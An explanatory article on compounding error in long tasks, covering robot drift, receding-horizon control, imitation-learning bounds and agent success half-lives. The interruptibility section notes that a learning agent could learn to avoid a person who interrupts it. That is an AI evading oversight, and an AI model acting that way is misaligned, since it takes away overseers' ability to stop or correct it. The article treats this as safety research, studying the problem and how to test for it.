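# Receding-horizon replanning and interruptibility as responses to compounding error

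## What are compounding error, replanning and interruption?

Compounding error is error that grows along a task because each mistake changes the situation in which later decisions are made. It arises wherever a machine takes many actions in a row, such as a robot crossing a floor, a car keeping to its lane, or a language model working through a long programming job. One remedy is replanning, which means making a new plan from the point the machine has actually reached. Another is interruption, which means ending or overriding what the machine is doing, either because it meets a condition for abandoning the task or because an outside signal takes over. Replanning is mainly a subject of control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate their own behaviour. Much of the formal work on interruption comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to increase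 a numerical score.

### A robot with a worn wheel

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across an office building, from the loading bay to a doorway on the far side of an open hall. The trip takes 100 steps of half a metre each. One wheel is slightly worn, so the robot turns a tenth of a degree to the left at the start of every step.

The first step puts the robot less than a millimetre off its line. Each small turn changes the direction of every step that follows, so a slip at the start of the trip moves the robot much further off its line than the same slip near the end. The robot is 5 centimetres to the left of its line after 10 steps, 1.1 metres after 50, and about 4.4 metres after 100, by which point it has hit the wall. If the slips were unconnected, a hundred of them would add up to about 9 centimetres, and the robot would still fit through the doorway.

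The agent is whatever picks the actions, here the robot's control program. The state is the situation at one moment, in enough detail that nothing earlier would help predict what comes next. Here it includes the robot's position and heading, the parcel on its back, and the people in the hall. An observation is what the sensors deliver, such as a camera image, and it usually leaves out part of the state, such as whatever stands behind a pillar. An action is one command to the motors.

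After each action the agent also receives a reward, a number that scores the step. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a rabbit on a small grid that gains points for reaching a carrot and loses many more for entering a hazardous square. The delivery robot might gain 10 points for passing through the doorway with its parcel, lose 5 for touching a wall and get nothing otherwise. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over time, so a detour that earns nothing for 20 steps can still be the right choice.

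Control engineers write the same thing as a rule for how the state changes. In the notation of Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, it is

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, eₜ)

where x is the state, u the action, e a random disturbance and f the rule by which the world turns one state into the next. For the robot, a skid on a wet tile belongs to e. The worn wheel belongs to f, since it acts in the same way at every step.

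The agent rarely has access to f, but it may have a model that predicts what its actions will lead to. The robot's model could be as simple as "a forward command moves the robot half a metre straight ahead", which is wrong by a tenth of a degree. Engineers can derive a model from physics or fit one to data, and some agents don't use one.

Every agent has a policy, the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. Unlike a plan, which is a list of actions drawn up in advance, a policy specifies an action for any observation. For example, a policy might be to steer right if the doorway appears to the right of the image's centre.

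### Following a fixed plan, or looking before each step

Suppose the control program plans the whole trip at the loading bay. Its model predicts that the robot will travel straight, so the plan is 100 forward commands. The robot then carries them out without consulting its camera. Carrying out planned actions without using new observations is called open-loop execution. The robot ends up 4.4 metres to the left because the part of the program that issues commands never receives any information about the drift, so it can't correct for it. Open-loop execution takes little computation, and it can be accurate enough for short trips. Over ten steps, the same robot would have been 5 centimetres off, which is close enough to get through most doorways.

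In closed-loop execution, the agent chooses each action based on the latest observation. Before every step, the robot takes a camera image, finds the doorway and steers towards it. The worn wheel still turns the robot a tenth of a degree each time, but the next image shows the doorway slightly to the right of centre, so the next command includes a small turn to the right. This works even if the robot never diagnoses the wheel or corrects its model. Recht explains that control problems normally call for a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions because, when disturbances are unpredictable, a controller that observes the state before acting can keep reducing the uncertainty through feedback.

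However, looking first helps only if the policy turns the observation into a good action, and a policy learned from examples may fail to do so. Suppose the building's staff train the robot by steering it across the hall a few hundred times, always down the middle, and a learning program then fits a policy that copies them. The training images all show the hall from the middle. If the robot strays to one side, its camera captures a view unlike any of them, the policy responds with a poorer action, and the robot strays further into even less familiar views. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how one mistake can bring observations completely different from those in the expert's demonstrations, which lead to further errors. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*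 (2024) gives the same example with a car on a track, trained on recordings of an expert who always stays near the centre of the lane.

Distribution shift is the gap between the situations a policy was trained on and those its own actions bring about. It makes the next mistake more likely, whereas the worn wheel made each early mistake more harmful. Both count as compounding error, and distribution shift can affect even a robot that looks before every step.

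### Task length, planning horizon and replanning interval

Between one plan for the whole trip and a fresh decision at every step lies a range of settings, and three letters describe it.

- T is the task length, the number of steps in the whole task. For the delivery robot T = 100.
- H is the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead that a plan covers.
- k is the replanning interval, the number of steps the agent executes before it plans again. It can't exceed H, since the agent would run out of plan.

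Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, means planning H steps ahead, executing the first k, observing, and planning again. The table shows how different settings would affect the robot, assuming that each observation gives the exact position and heading and that each new plan begins by correcting the heading.

| H | k | Plans per trip | Sideways drift between two observations |
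|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 4.4 m |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 18 cm |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 1.3 cm |
| 20 | 1 | 100 | under 1 mm |

H sets how far ahead the robot plans, and k sets how much of the plan it follows before it looks again. With H = 20 the robot plans 10 metres ahead, far enough to start steering around a pillar in good time. With k = 5 it follows only the first 2.5 metres of that plan before looking again. The last three rows have the same H and differ only in k.

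Papers use these terms inconsistently. Robotics papers often call H the "prediction horizon" and k the "execution horizon", as Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) do in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Ross and colleagues use "task horizon" for T. More confusingly, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives "open loop planning" as another name for model predictive control, although the agent there takes one step and then replans. The label is defensible because each plan is a fixed list of actions that doesn't depend on what the agent might observe along the way. But the execution is closed-loop, since the agent receives a new observation before every action.

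H and k also apply to agents that have no model and do no planning in the ordinary sense. In action chunking, common in robots that learn from demonstrations, a policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot executes some or all of it open-loop. H is the length of the sequence, and k is the number of actions the robot executes before it queries the policy again. A large k reduces what Zeng and colleagues call reactivity, the frequency at which the policy adjusts its behaviour to execution errors or unexpected changes around it.

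### Replanning, stopping and being interrupted

In replanning, the agent stays in control and keeps the same goal, changing only its route. For example, if a catering trolley blocks the robot's path halfway across the hall, the robot detects it with its camera, plans a way around it, and delivers the parcel a few steps late.

On another day the door is locked. The robot can observe this and replan repeatedly, but no sequence of steps leads through a locked door. It needs a stop rule, a condition under which the agent itself ends or abandons what it is doing. For example, it could give up once three plans in a row have failed to bring it closer to its goal. Stopping need not be final, since the robot could send a message to the mailroom and wait for an answer.

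Asking is also sensible when an instruction is missing. Suppose the label on the parcel reads "reception" and the building has two reception desks. More planning won't settle which one the sender meant. Anthropic, the AI company, distinguishes for its own agents between gaps in a plan that an agent can fill by looking up information and questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. An agent may do the wrong job if it never stops to ask, but stopping at every doubt would take away most of its usefulness.

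An interruption is a signal from outside the agent's own decision-making that overrides its current behaviour. Suppose part of the floor is freshly varnished but looks exactly like dry floor to the robot's camera. Every observation matches the plan, so replanning produces the same route and no stop rule is triggered. A cleaner sees where the robot is heading and interrupts it by pressing the red button on its back.

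An agent's interruption policy is the behaviour it follows after someone or something interrupts it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the examples of immediately halting all motion and stepping away from a cliff. Halting is not always safer. A delivery robot that stops in a fire exit blocks it, so its designers might prefer it to roll to the nearest wall. Orseau and Armstrong add that an agent should be interruptible only in the ways its designers have specified, not by anyone at any time.

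A robot that stops itself and one that a cleaner switches off can look the same, but only the second has been interrupted, because the decision came from outside the robot's policy. The outside signal doesn't have to come from a person. Orseau and Armstrong also allow for automatic detection that the robot is at the edge of a cliff. A safety circuit that cuts the motors when the bumper touches something is therefore an interruption, even though it is bolted to the robot, because the policy plays no part in it.

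The same division appears in software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a programming agent built on the company's language model, Claude. It works until it finishes the task, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). When users interrupted, it was most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). As in the cleaner example, the person had information that the agent lacked. Not every interruption pointed to a mistake, since in 7% of cases the users had enough help to continue alone. Claude sorted the cases into these groups, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

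The three responses fit together because replanning has two requirements. The error must show up in the agent's observations, and the remaining steps must be able to repair it. The trolley meets both requirements. With the locked door, the remaining steps can't repair the error, and with the varnish, the agent can't observe it. A faulty sensor is a harder case. If a knock has twisted the robot's camera by a few degrees, the robot will steer towards the wrong spot each time it looks, and replanning more often only repeats the error more often. A person standing in the hall can easily see this. Some errors can't be repaired once they have happened, such as dropping a parcel down a stairwell, so a stop or an interruption helps only if it comes beforehand.

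Replanning and interruption also interact in practice. If the robot checks for the button signal only when it replans, then with k = 20 it may travel up to 10 metres after the cleaner presses the button. If she pushes the robot to another part of the hall before releasing it, its old plan no longer starts from where it is, so it has to replan. And if the robot is still learning from reward, every interruption that prevents a delivery could teach it to keep away from the cleaner. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not, in the limit, teach it to avoid or seek interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provides a small environment for testing this property.

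## How fast do small errors grow over a long task?

The delivery robot with the worn wheel was about ninety times as far off its line after 100 steps as after 10. In some other tasks the error grows exponentially, and in others the length of the task hardly matters. Most of the difference comes from how a mistake affects later steps.

### When a single mistake is fatal

The simplest growth law applies to a task that succeeds only if every step does, with the same independent chance of failure at each one. An example is typing a long code into a keypad that has no display and no delete key. If each step succeeds with probability p, then

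P(success) = pᵀ

If each step is 99% reliable, the chance of success is 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000. The chance halves every 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability this half-life is 693 steps, so a tenth of the error rate allows tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The pᵀ law assumes that an early step has no effect on the reliability of a later one so, strictly speaking, errors don't compound under it. This makes it a useful baseline: a success rate below pᵀ suggests that later steps are riskier than earlier ones, and a rate above it suggests that the agent can recover from errors.

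### Do AI agents have a half-life?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies this law to agents built on language models. The data came from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on software and research tasks and records how long people take on the same tasks. METR summarises each agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

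Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard rate. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for 80% success should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the half-life, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model in the data, the 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from 0.32 within the margin of error.

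Other agents fit a constant hazard rate less well. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts about three. Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing the data fitted with a Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter to the exponential curve. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard rate, and a shape below 1 means one that falls with time. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, so Ord concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. He also warned that 99% horizons are very uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give values that differ by a factor of 20.

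The conclusion that risk falls during a task may not follow. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length can't show that risk falls within tasks, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%, and that neither risk changes. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, so the surviving attempts are mainly at the safer tasks and their average risk has fallen to 2.2%.

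Running each task more than once helps to separate the two explanations. If the risk per minute on a given task is constant, the chance of succeeding at it twice equals the chance of succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. A plot of the chance of two successes against task length should therefore match the single-run curve shifted by one doubling. The shift is larger if the risk falls during the task and smaller if it rises.

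In METR's records of individual runs, Zhao found no agent whose shift was reliably larger than one doubling. For the five strongest agents in the earlier of two data releases, the shift was reliably smaller, which points to a rising risk. In the later release, this result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and it disappears for tasks that METR timed with actual people. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with these data, such as that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Even if the assumptions hold, the smaller shifts could occur because long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest. The half-life remains a fair rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but there is little basis for extrapolating it to 99% reliability.

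Lengthening the same task is a cleaner experiment. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine language models, mostly small or old, on synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps. A curve of the form pᵀ, where p is a constant chance of success at each of T steps, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. However, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of the long runs to 44% in the last third, so the risk of error per step was not constant. Mittal's projections to longer tasks are unreliable. A per-step reliability of 0.61 implies 2% success after 8 steps, but the paper gives 42%.

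*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten language models on tasks of four lengths. One of them, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of the short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the law predicts 0.758⁴ = 33%, but the model solved 22%. The paper attributes the gap to agents persisting in an error once they have made it. Persistence alone can't account for the gap, because pᵀ already assumes that one error fails the task. The longer tasks may have been harder from the beginning. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, which errors from earlier subtasks can't explain.

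### When the agent can repair its mistakes

If errors can be undone, pᵀ no longer describes the chance of success. Suppose that at each step a task in good order goes wrong with probability a = 0.01, and a task that has gone wrong returns to good order with probability r = 0.2. In the long run, as many steps lead into trouble as out of it. If w is the share of time spent wrong, then (1 − w)a = wr, which gives

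w = a / (a + r) = 0.01 / 0.21 = 4.8%

The share comes close to this value within about ten steps and then stays there. A task of 100 steps and a task of 10,000 steps therefore both have about a 95% chance of ending in good order. The first law would give 37% for the shorter task and practically zero for the longer one. The total number of steps spent wrong still grows in proportion to T.

Only the ratio of a to r matters, so halving the chance of repair does as much harm as doubling the rate of mistakes. But the first law applies again if even a few errors are irreparable. If one mistake in twenty is irreparable, the agent makes such a mistake in about 0.05% of steps. Its chance of avoiding one is then 95% over 100 steps, but only 61% over 1,000.

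In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) report error rates for real agents, based on human labels of each step as correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use, which here means work in an interactive terminal. After a wrong step, the next step was wrong 40.4% of the time in software engineering and 58.1% in computer use.

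With these numbers, the formula implies that 4.8% and 11% of the agents' steps would be wrong, but only 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake went on to solve the task. A run can fail with few wrong steps because a correct step doesn't have to repair an earlier mistake. An agent that has misread its instructions can keep taking steps that are sensible on the available evidence, and 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct. The r in the formula has to be the chance of repairing the task, and the step labels overstate that chance.

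The jump from 3% to 40% probably also overstates how much one error causes the next. Many errors, and many of the errors that follow them, occur in hard tasks, so pooling all runs makes errors seem to cause later ones even where they don't. Some of the effect may be real, for instance because a language model rereads its earlier errors before taking its next step.

How often agents recover seems to depend heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had no comparable way to check whether a fix had worked.

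*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent never recovered from its error. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. In 72% of the 95 failed runs examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contained only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

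### When mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

Recovery is hardest when the agent has never seen the situation it is in, as with the robot trained only on trips down the middle of the hall. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell worked out how much harm this distribution shift can do. Suppose a learned policy performs a task of T steps, disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step in situations the expert meets, and loses 1 point for each wrong step. The chance that it makes its first mistake at any particular step is at most ε. From then on it may be in unfamiliar territory, where nothing limits its error rate, so every remaining step could be wrong. A first mistake at the start loses up to T points, and one halfway through loses up to about T/2. Multiplying each of these losses by ε and adding them up gives an expected loss of roughly εT²/2, and Ross and Bagnell's bound is εT². With ε = 0.001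 and T = 100 the bound is 10 points, and doubling the task length quadruples it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes an example from Ross and Bagnell, with only three states, in which the loss does grow quadratically.

The usual remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in a 2011 paper on no-regret learning. In DAgger, the learner's policy controls the robot while the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The learner then trains on the existing data plus these new records. In the hall, the building's staff would let the robot stray and note the correct steering command for each off-centre view.

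After this training, the number of points lost to a mistake depends on how easily the expert could recover from it. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter μ as the most points that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over from the next step. The bound then becomes μεT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. If μ = 1, the bound for ε = 0.001 and T = 100 is 0.1 points instead of 10. If the robot works beside an open stairwell, a single wrong turn can lose all the remaining points, so μ is close to T and the bound is about εT² again.

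Foster and colleagues also showed that behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recorded demonstrations without consulting the expert again, often does better than εT². They trained the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action. They proved the result by analysing whole demonstrations instead of single steps.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, one of them identical to the expert's, and 1,000 recorded trips. A candidate that would depart from the expert on at least 1% of trips has at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.00004, of matching all the recordings. With more than 95% probability, none of the 1,000 candidates is both that unreliable and a match for every recording, so any candidate that matches them all will complete at least 99% of new trips without departing from the expert. The argument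 doesn't depend on the trip length T, so the result is the same for 100 steps as for 10,000.

The dependence on T disappears only if the total reward stays within a fixed range as the task gets longer, as it does when the robot earns 10 points at the doorway and nothing before. If every step can lose a point, the gap in reward between the learned policy and the expert grows in proportion to T. The set of candidate policies must not grow with T either, which usually means using one policy at every step. Learning a separate policy for each step makes the gap grow with T² again, and an expert who acts partly at random can have the same effect. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With rewards scaled so that the total didn't depend on task length, longer tasks did not increase the gap.

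### When actions are continuous

The argument about matching demonstrations holds only if the policy can reproduce the expert's action exactly. This is possible when the action is a keystroke or a word, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learned policy will almost always be slightly off, starting at the first step.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this can make errors grow exponentially, even in systems that appear forgiving. The systems in their main theorem are exponentially stable, which means that the effect of a push dies away exponentially fast. The expert is also smooth and deterministic, so a small change in the state leads to a small change in the action. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements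 in Behavior Cloning*, restate the result informally as Theorem A. For some of these systems, any method that learns a smooth policy from demonstrations alone must suffer

error in use ≥ constant × Cᵀ × error on the expert's data

for some C greater than 1. The policy may include random noise, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the state, but it may not use memory of earlier states. If C were 1.1, for example, Cᵀ would be 2.6 after 10 steps and about 13,800 after 100.

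For example, let x be a robot's distance from the line it should follow, and suppose that without steering x shrinks to 0.9x at each step. The expert hardly ever leaves the line, so the demonstrations contain only tiny values of x and give little information about how to respond to larger ones. Suppose the learned policy steers in the wrong direction, adding 0.2x, so that each step turns x into 1.1x. If the robot starts 1 millimetre off the line, the policy's first error is only 0.2 millimetres, which would be easy to miss in training. But the robot is about 12 centimetres off the line after 50 steps and about 14 metres off after 100.

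The learner in this example could avoid trouble by never steering, so the proof rules that out by using two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner is facing. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly, and any policy that imitates well makes one of them unstable. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, the learned policies ended up further off course than random commands or no commands.

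The theorem concerns the worst cases. Policies with memory, abrupt switches or more complex randomness can escape its bound, and executing several predicted actions open-loop is one way to do this. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual route also help. If the system is unstable on its own, no policy or learning method can rule out exponential growth unless the demonstrations spread this widely or the learner can interact with the expert or the system. Errors do not always grow exponentially, however. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues tested has continuous actions, and its performance did not get worse with task length.

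### When a model predicts from its own predictions

An agent that plans with a model can accumulate error before it has moved at all. The model predicts the next state, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the following one, and so on. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single prediction. Let L be the sensitivity of the real system, the largest factor by which a gap between two states can grow in one step when the agent takes the same action in both. At each step, the existing gap between prediction and reality grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most ε. After k steps the gap is at most

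ε + εL + εL² + … + εLᵏ⁻¹ = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1.1, this is 16ε after 10 steps and 1,164ε after 50. If ε is 1 millimetre, that is 1.6 centimetres and 1.2 metres. With L = 1, the errors add up to kε, and with L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10ε for any number of steps. These are upper limits, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The delivery robot's drift grew with the square of the number of steps, between the linear (L = 1) and exponential (L = 1.1) cases.

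*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the open challenges for learned models of the physical world. Planning adds to the problem because a planner compares many action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted result. A sequence can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose a robot can take any of 1,000 routes across a building, all of which take 60 seconds, and the model's estimates average 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 5. The fastest-looking route will have an estimate of about 44 seconds. With a million routes, the lowest estimate would be about 36 seconds, but the robot would still need 60. A more thorough search therefore makes the prediction for the chosen route less accurate.

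In that example the robot is only late. The consequences are worse if the model mistakes a glass partition for open space. Few of the training trips would have come near the partition, so the model's average error could still be low. But the planner will choose the route through the glass because it is shorter than any real route. The formula doesn't cover this case, since ε bounds the error only in situations where the model is accurate, and the model is wrong about the partition.

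### Which law fits which task

The table matches each law to the kind of task it describes.

| Kind of task | What one mistake does | Growth with length |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a code with no way to correct it | Ends the attempt | Success falls as pᵀ |
| Programming with reliable tests | Costs some steps until the agent repairs it | The share of time spent wrong levels off |
| Copying an expert's keystrokes or words | Leads to situations missing from the training data | Cost up to εT², often εT or less |
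| Copying an expert's steering or joint movements | Can provoke a larger mistake at the next step | Up to Cᵀ in the worst cases |
| Predicting many steps ahead with a model | Shifts the starting point of the next prediction | Levels off if L < 1, exponential if L > 1 |

Many real tasks belong in more than one row. A robot carrying glasses across a room can correct its steering but can't repair a dropped glass, so the first law governs the breakages and another governs the route. Researchers can find out which law dominates by introducing a small error on purpose and observing whether it fades, persists or grows. Zhao recommends a version of this test for AI agents, in which researchers run the same task repeatedly at several lengths and insert errors along the way.

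## Why does replanning from the observed state limit error?

A model's prediction errors can build up for as long as a plan lasts. When the agent replans from a new observation, the next plan starts from the state the agent has actually reached, so errors in the old predictions do not carry over. If the agent replans every k steps, prediction errors can grow for only k steps instead of T.

### The procedure

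A receding-horizon controller repeats four operations until the task is over:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Search for the sequence of H actions with the lowest predicted cost from that state.
3. Execute the first k actions of the sequence.
4. Discard the rest and start again.

To compare sequences, the controller adds up

c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + V(state after H steps)

Here x₀ is the observed state, and the later states are the model's predictions. The function c is the cost of a single step, for example in time, battery charge and distance from the intended line, and is equivalent to a reward with the sign reversed. The terminal value V estimates the remaining cost of finishing the task from the state where the plan ends.

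With H = 20, the delivery robot's plan covers only 10 of the 50 metres to the doorway. V could be the number of steps left from the end of the plan. If V were zero, the best-scoring plan might be to stand still, since driving uses up the battery and the reward for reaching the doorway lies beyond the horizon.

H and V can partly replace each other. As Recht points out, a longer horizon makes the accuracy of V matter less and the accuracy of the model matter more. With a perfect V, looking one step ahead would be enough.

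V can also be learned from experience. Recht describes how Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli had a radio-controlled car improve its V while driving laps. The V of a state was the cost that followed the car's last visit to it, or infinity if the car had never been there. Each plan therefore had to end in a state from which the car had already managed to continue. After a few laps, the controller drove better than a human operator.

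Game-playing programs use the same combination. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) describes an off-line training algorithm, which prepares an evaluation of positions before the game, and an on-line play algorithm, which searches ahead from the current position. One of its main examples is AlphaZero, which plays chess. Bertsekas connects the two algorithms through Newton's method, a numerical technique that turns a small error into a much smaller one when it starts close enough to a solution. This helps explain why a rough V can still lead to good actions.

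### Origins in process control

The procedure first became common in chemical plants and refineries. Rawlings and McAllister's *Harmonizing the use of optimization and feedback in process operations and control* traces the background to the 1910s to 1930s, when engineers began to regulate temperature, pressure and liquid levels automatically. Their analog controllers responded to each measurement but did not compute plans. Methods for computing optimal plans developed rapidly in the late 1950s and early 1960s, but at first they had little effect on industrial practice.

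A 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus describes the whole procedure: measure the state, "compute very rapidly for the open-loop control function", use the first part of the result for a short time, and then measure again. The passage is so casual that Rawlings and McAllister think the idea was common knowledge among control theorists by the early 1960s, and they see no point in looking for an inventor. Computers were not yet fast enough for the theorists to use it. In the 1970s the process industries built working systems, such as IDCOM and DMC, and flight control, robotics, heating and power systems later adopted the method.

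Researchers in chemical production scheduling computed optimal schedules early on but gave little thought to feedback until around 2012. At a meeting in 2017, Rawlings asked a speaker why a plant wouldn't reschedule whenever new information arrived. The speaker replied that practitioners do not like changes to the schedule.

### Why the error stops growing

Suppose a robot is reversing with a trailer. Let x be the angle between the two in degrees, which should be zero. When a vehicle reverses, any angle tends to widen by itself, here by 10% per step. Steering changes the angle by u, and bumps in the floor change it by w, a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

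xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ + wₜ, with a = 1.1

The planner chooses actions that keep the predicted angle close to zero, with no penalty for steering. After observing the angle x, it chooses u = −1.1x, which brings the predicted angle to zero. The model predicts no bumps, so the angle should then stay at zero, and the later actions in the plan are all zero.

In reality, the first bump leaves an angle of w₀. One step later this has grown to 1.1w₀, and a second bump has added w₁. The bumps are independent, so their variances add up. After k steps without a new plan, the variance of the angle is

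1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = (a²ᵏ − 1)/(a² − 1)

The table gives the square root of this variance, the typical error just before the next plan. It also covers a system that neither amplifies nor corrects errors (a = 1.0) and one that corrects them on its own (a = 0.9).

| Steps since the last plan (k) | a = 1.1 | a = 1.0 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
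| 10 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 256 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 10 | 2.3 |

A real trailer would have jackknifed long before the angle reached 256 degrees. But if the robot replans every five steps, the typical error never exceeds 2.8 degrees, whether it has taken 100 steps or 10,000. The error still grows exponentially between replans, but each new plan restarts that growth from the beginning.

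The benefit depends heavily on a. At a = 0.9, a robot that never replans has a typical error of 2.3, and replanning at every step reduces it by a little more than half. At a = 1.1, the robot is useless without replanning. No planner can reduce the typical error below 1.0 in any of the three columns without predicting the bumps, because the latest bump always comes after the latest observation.

### Planning with a wrong model

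So far the planner has had the right value of a. Now suppose its model uses a = 1.0, so that it treats the trailer as neutral when the angle in fact widens by 10% per step. It chooses u = −x instead of −1.1x, and a tenth of each angle survives:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ − xₜ + wₜ = 0.1xₜ + wₜ

In the long run, the variance v satisfies v = 0.01v + 1, so v is about 1.01, compared with 1 under the correct model. The model is wrong about whether the system is stable, yet the error hardly changes, because the next observation shows the tenth of the error that remains and the next action removes most of it.

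This tolerance depends on frequent replanning. If the robot replans every k steps, the surviving tenth grows for another k − 1 steps before the next correction, so the angle at the end of each plan is 0.1 × 1.1ᵏ⁻¹ times the angle at its start. This factor is 0.24 for k = 10 and 0.98 for k = 25. For k = 26 it is 1.08, so the angle tends to increase from one plan to the next, and the error grows without limit even though the robot keeps replanning.

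The penalty for acting also matters. Recht simulated an idealised data centre with three heat sources, each of which warms by about 1% per step unless something cools it. The controller's objective penalised cooling 1,000 times as heavily as temperature error. A controller that used a model fitted to little data often failed to stabilise the system. If the model predicts that a source will cool by itself, the controller does little to cool it.

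Suppose the excess temperature of a single heat source actually grows by 1% per step, while the model predicts that it will shrink by 10%. With Recht's weights and a long planning horizon, the best action according to the model removes only about 0.5% of the excess at each step. The excess therefore keeps growing by about 0.5% per step, even though the controller observes it every time. The wrong model was harmless for the trailer because the objective did not penalize steering, so the planner always made a full correction.

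To deal with this, Recht and his colleagues estimated how wrong the model might be and chose a controller that works for every system within that range. In the simulation, this produced stable controllers far more reliably. Recht adds that trusting the fitted model seems to work quite well in industrial practice, and that finding reasonable conditions under which it is safe remains an open problem.

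### Errors that remain

Some errors survive even with a good model and a new plan at every step.

Suppose the floor slopes, which adds a constant bias of 2 degrees to the trailer's angle at every step, and the model leaves this out. Each plan targets zero, and each step ends at about 2 degrees. The error would grow to 32 degrees over ten steps without a new plan. Replanning prevents that growth but can't remove the 2 degrees, because every plan omits the slope.

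The remedy is disturbance estimation. After each step, the controller compares the observed angle with the predicted one. The difference consists of the slope and the latest bump. A single difference says little about the slope, but the bumps cancel out over many steps, so the controller keeps a running estimate b and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new difference:

new b = old b + 0.1 × (difference − old b)

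The controller then includes b in its next prediction and steers against it. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches on average 1.3 degrees after ten steps and 1.9 after thirty. Some noise from the bumps gets into the estimate and raises the variance of the angle from 1 to about 1.05. If the controller used a half instead of a tenth, it would find the slope within a few steps, but the variance would be 1.33.

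Replanning doesn't help after an irreversible error, such as a fall. Suppose the delivery robot has to drive past an open stairwell, and its sideways error has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre at each step. It observes and replans at every step, so the error doesn't accumulate. But if it plans to pass 2 centimetres from the edge, its chance of going over is still about 2.3% per step, or 37% over twenty steps.

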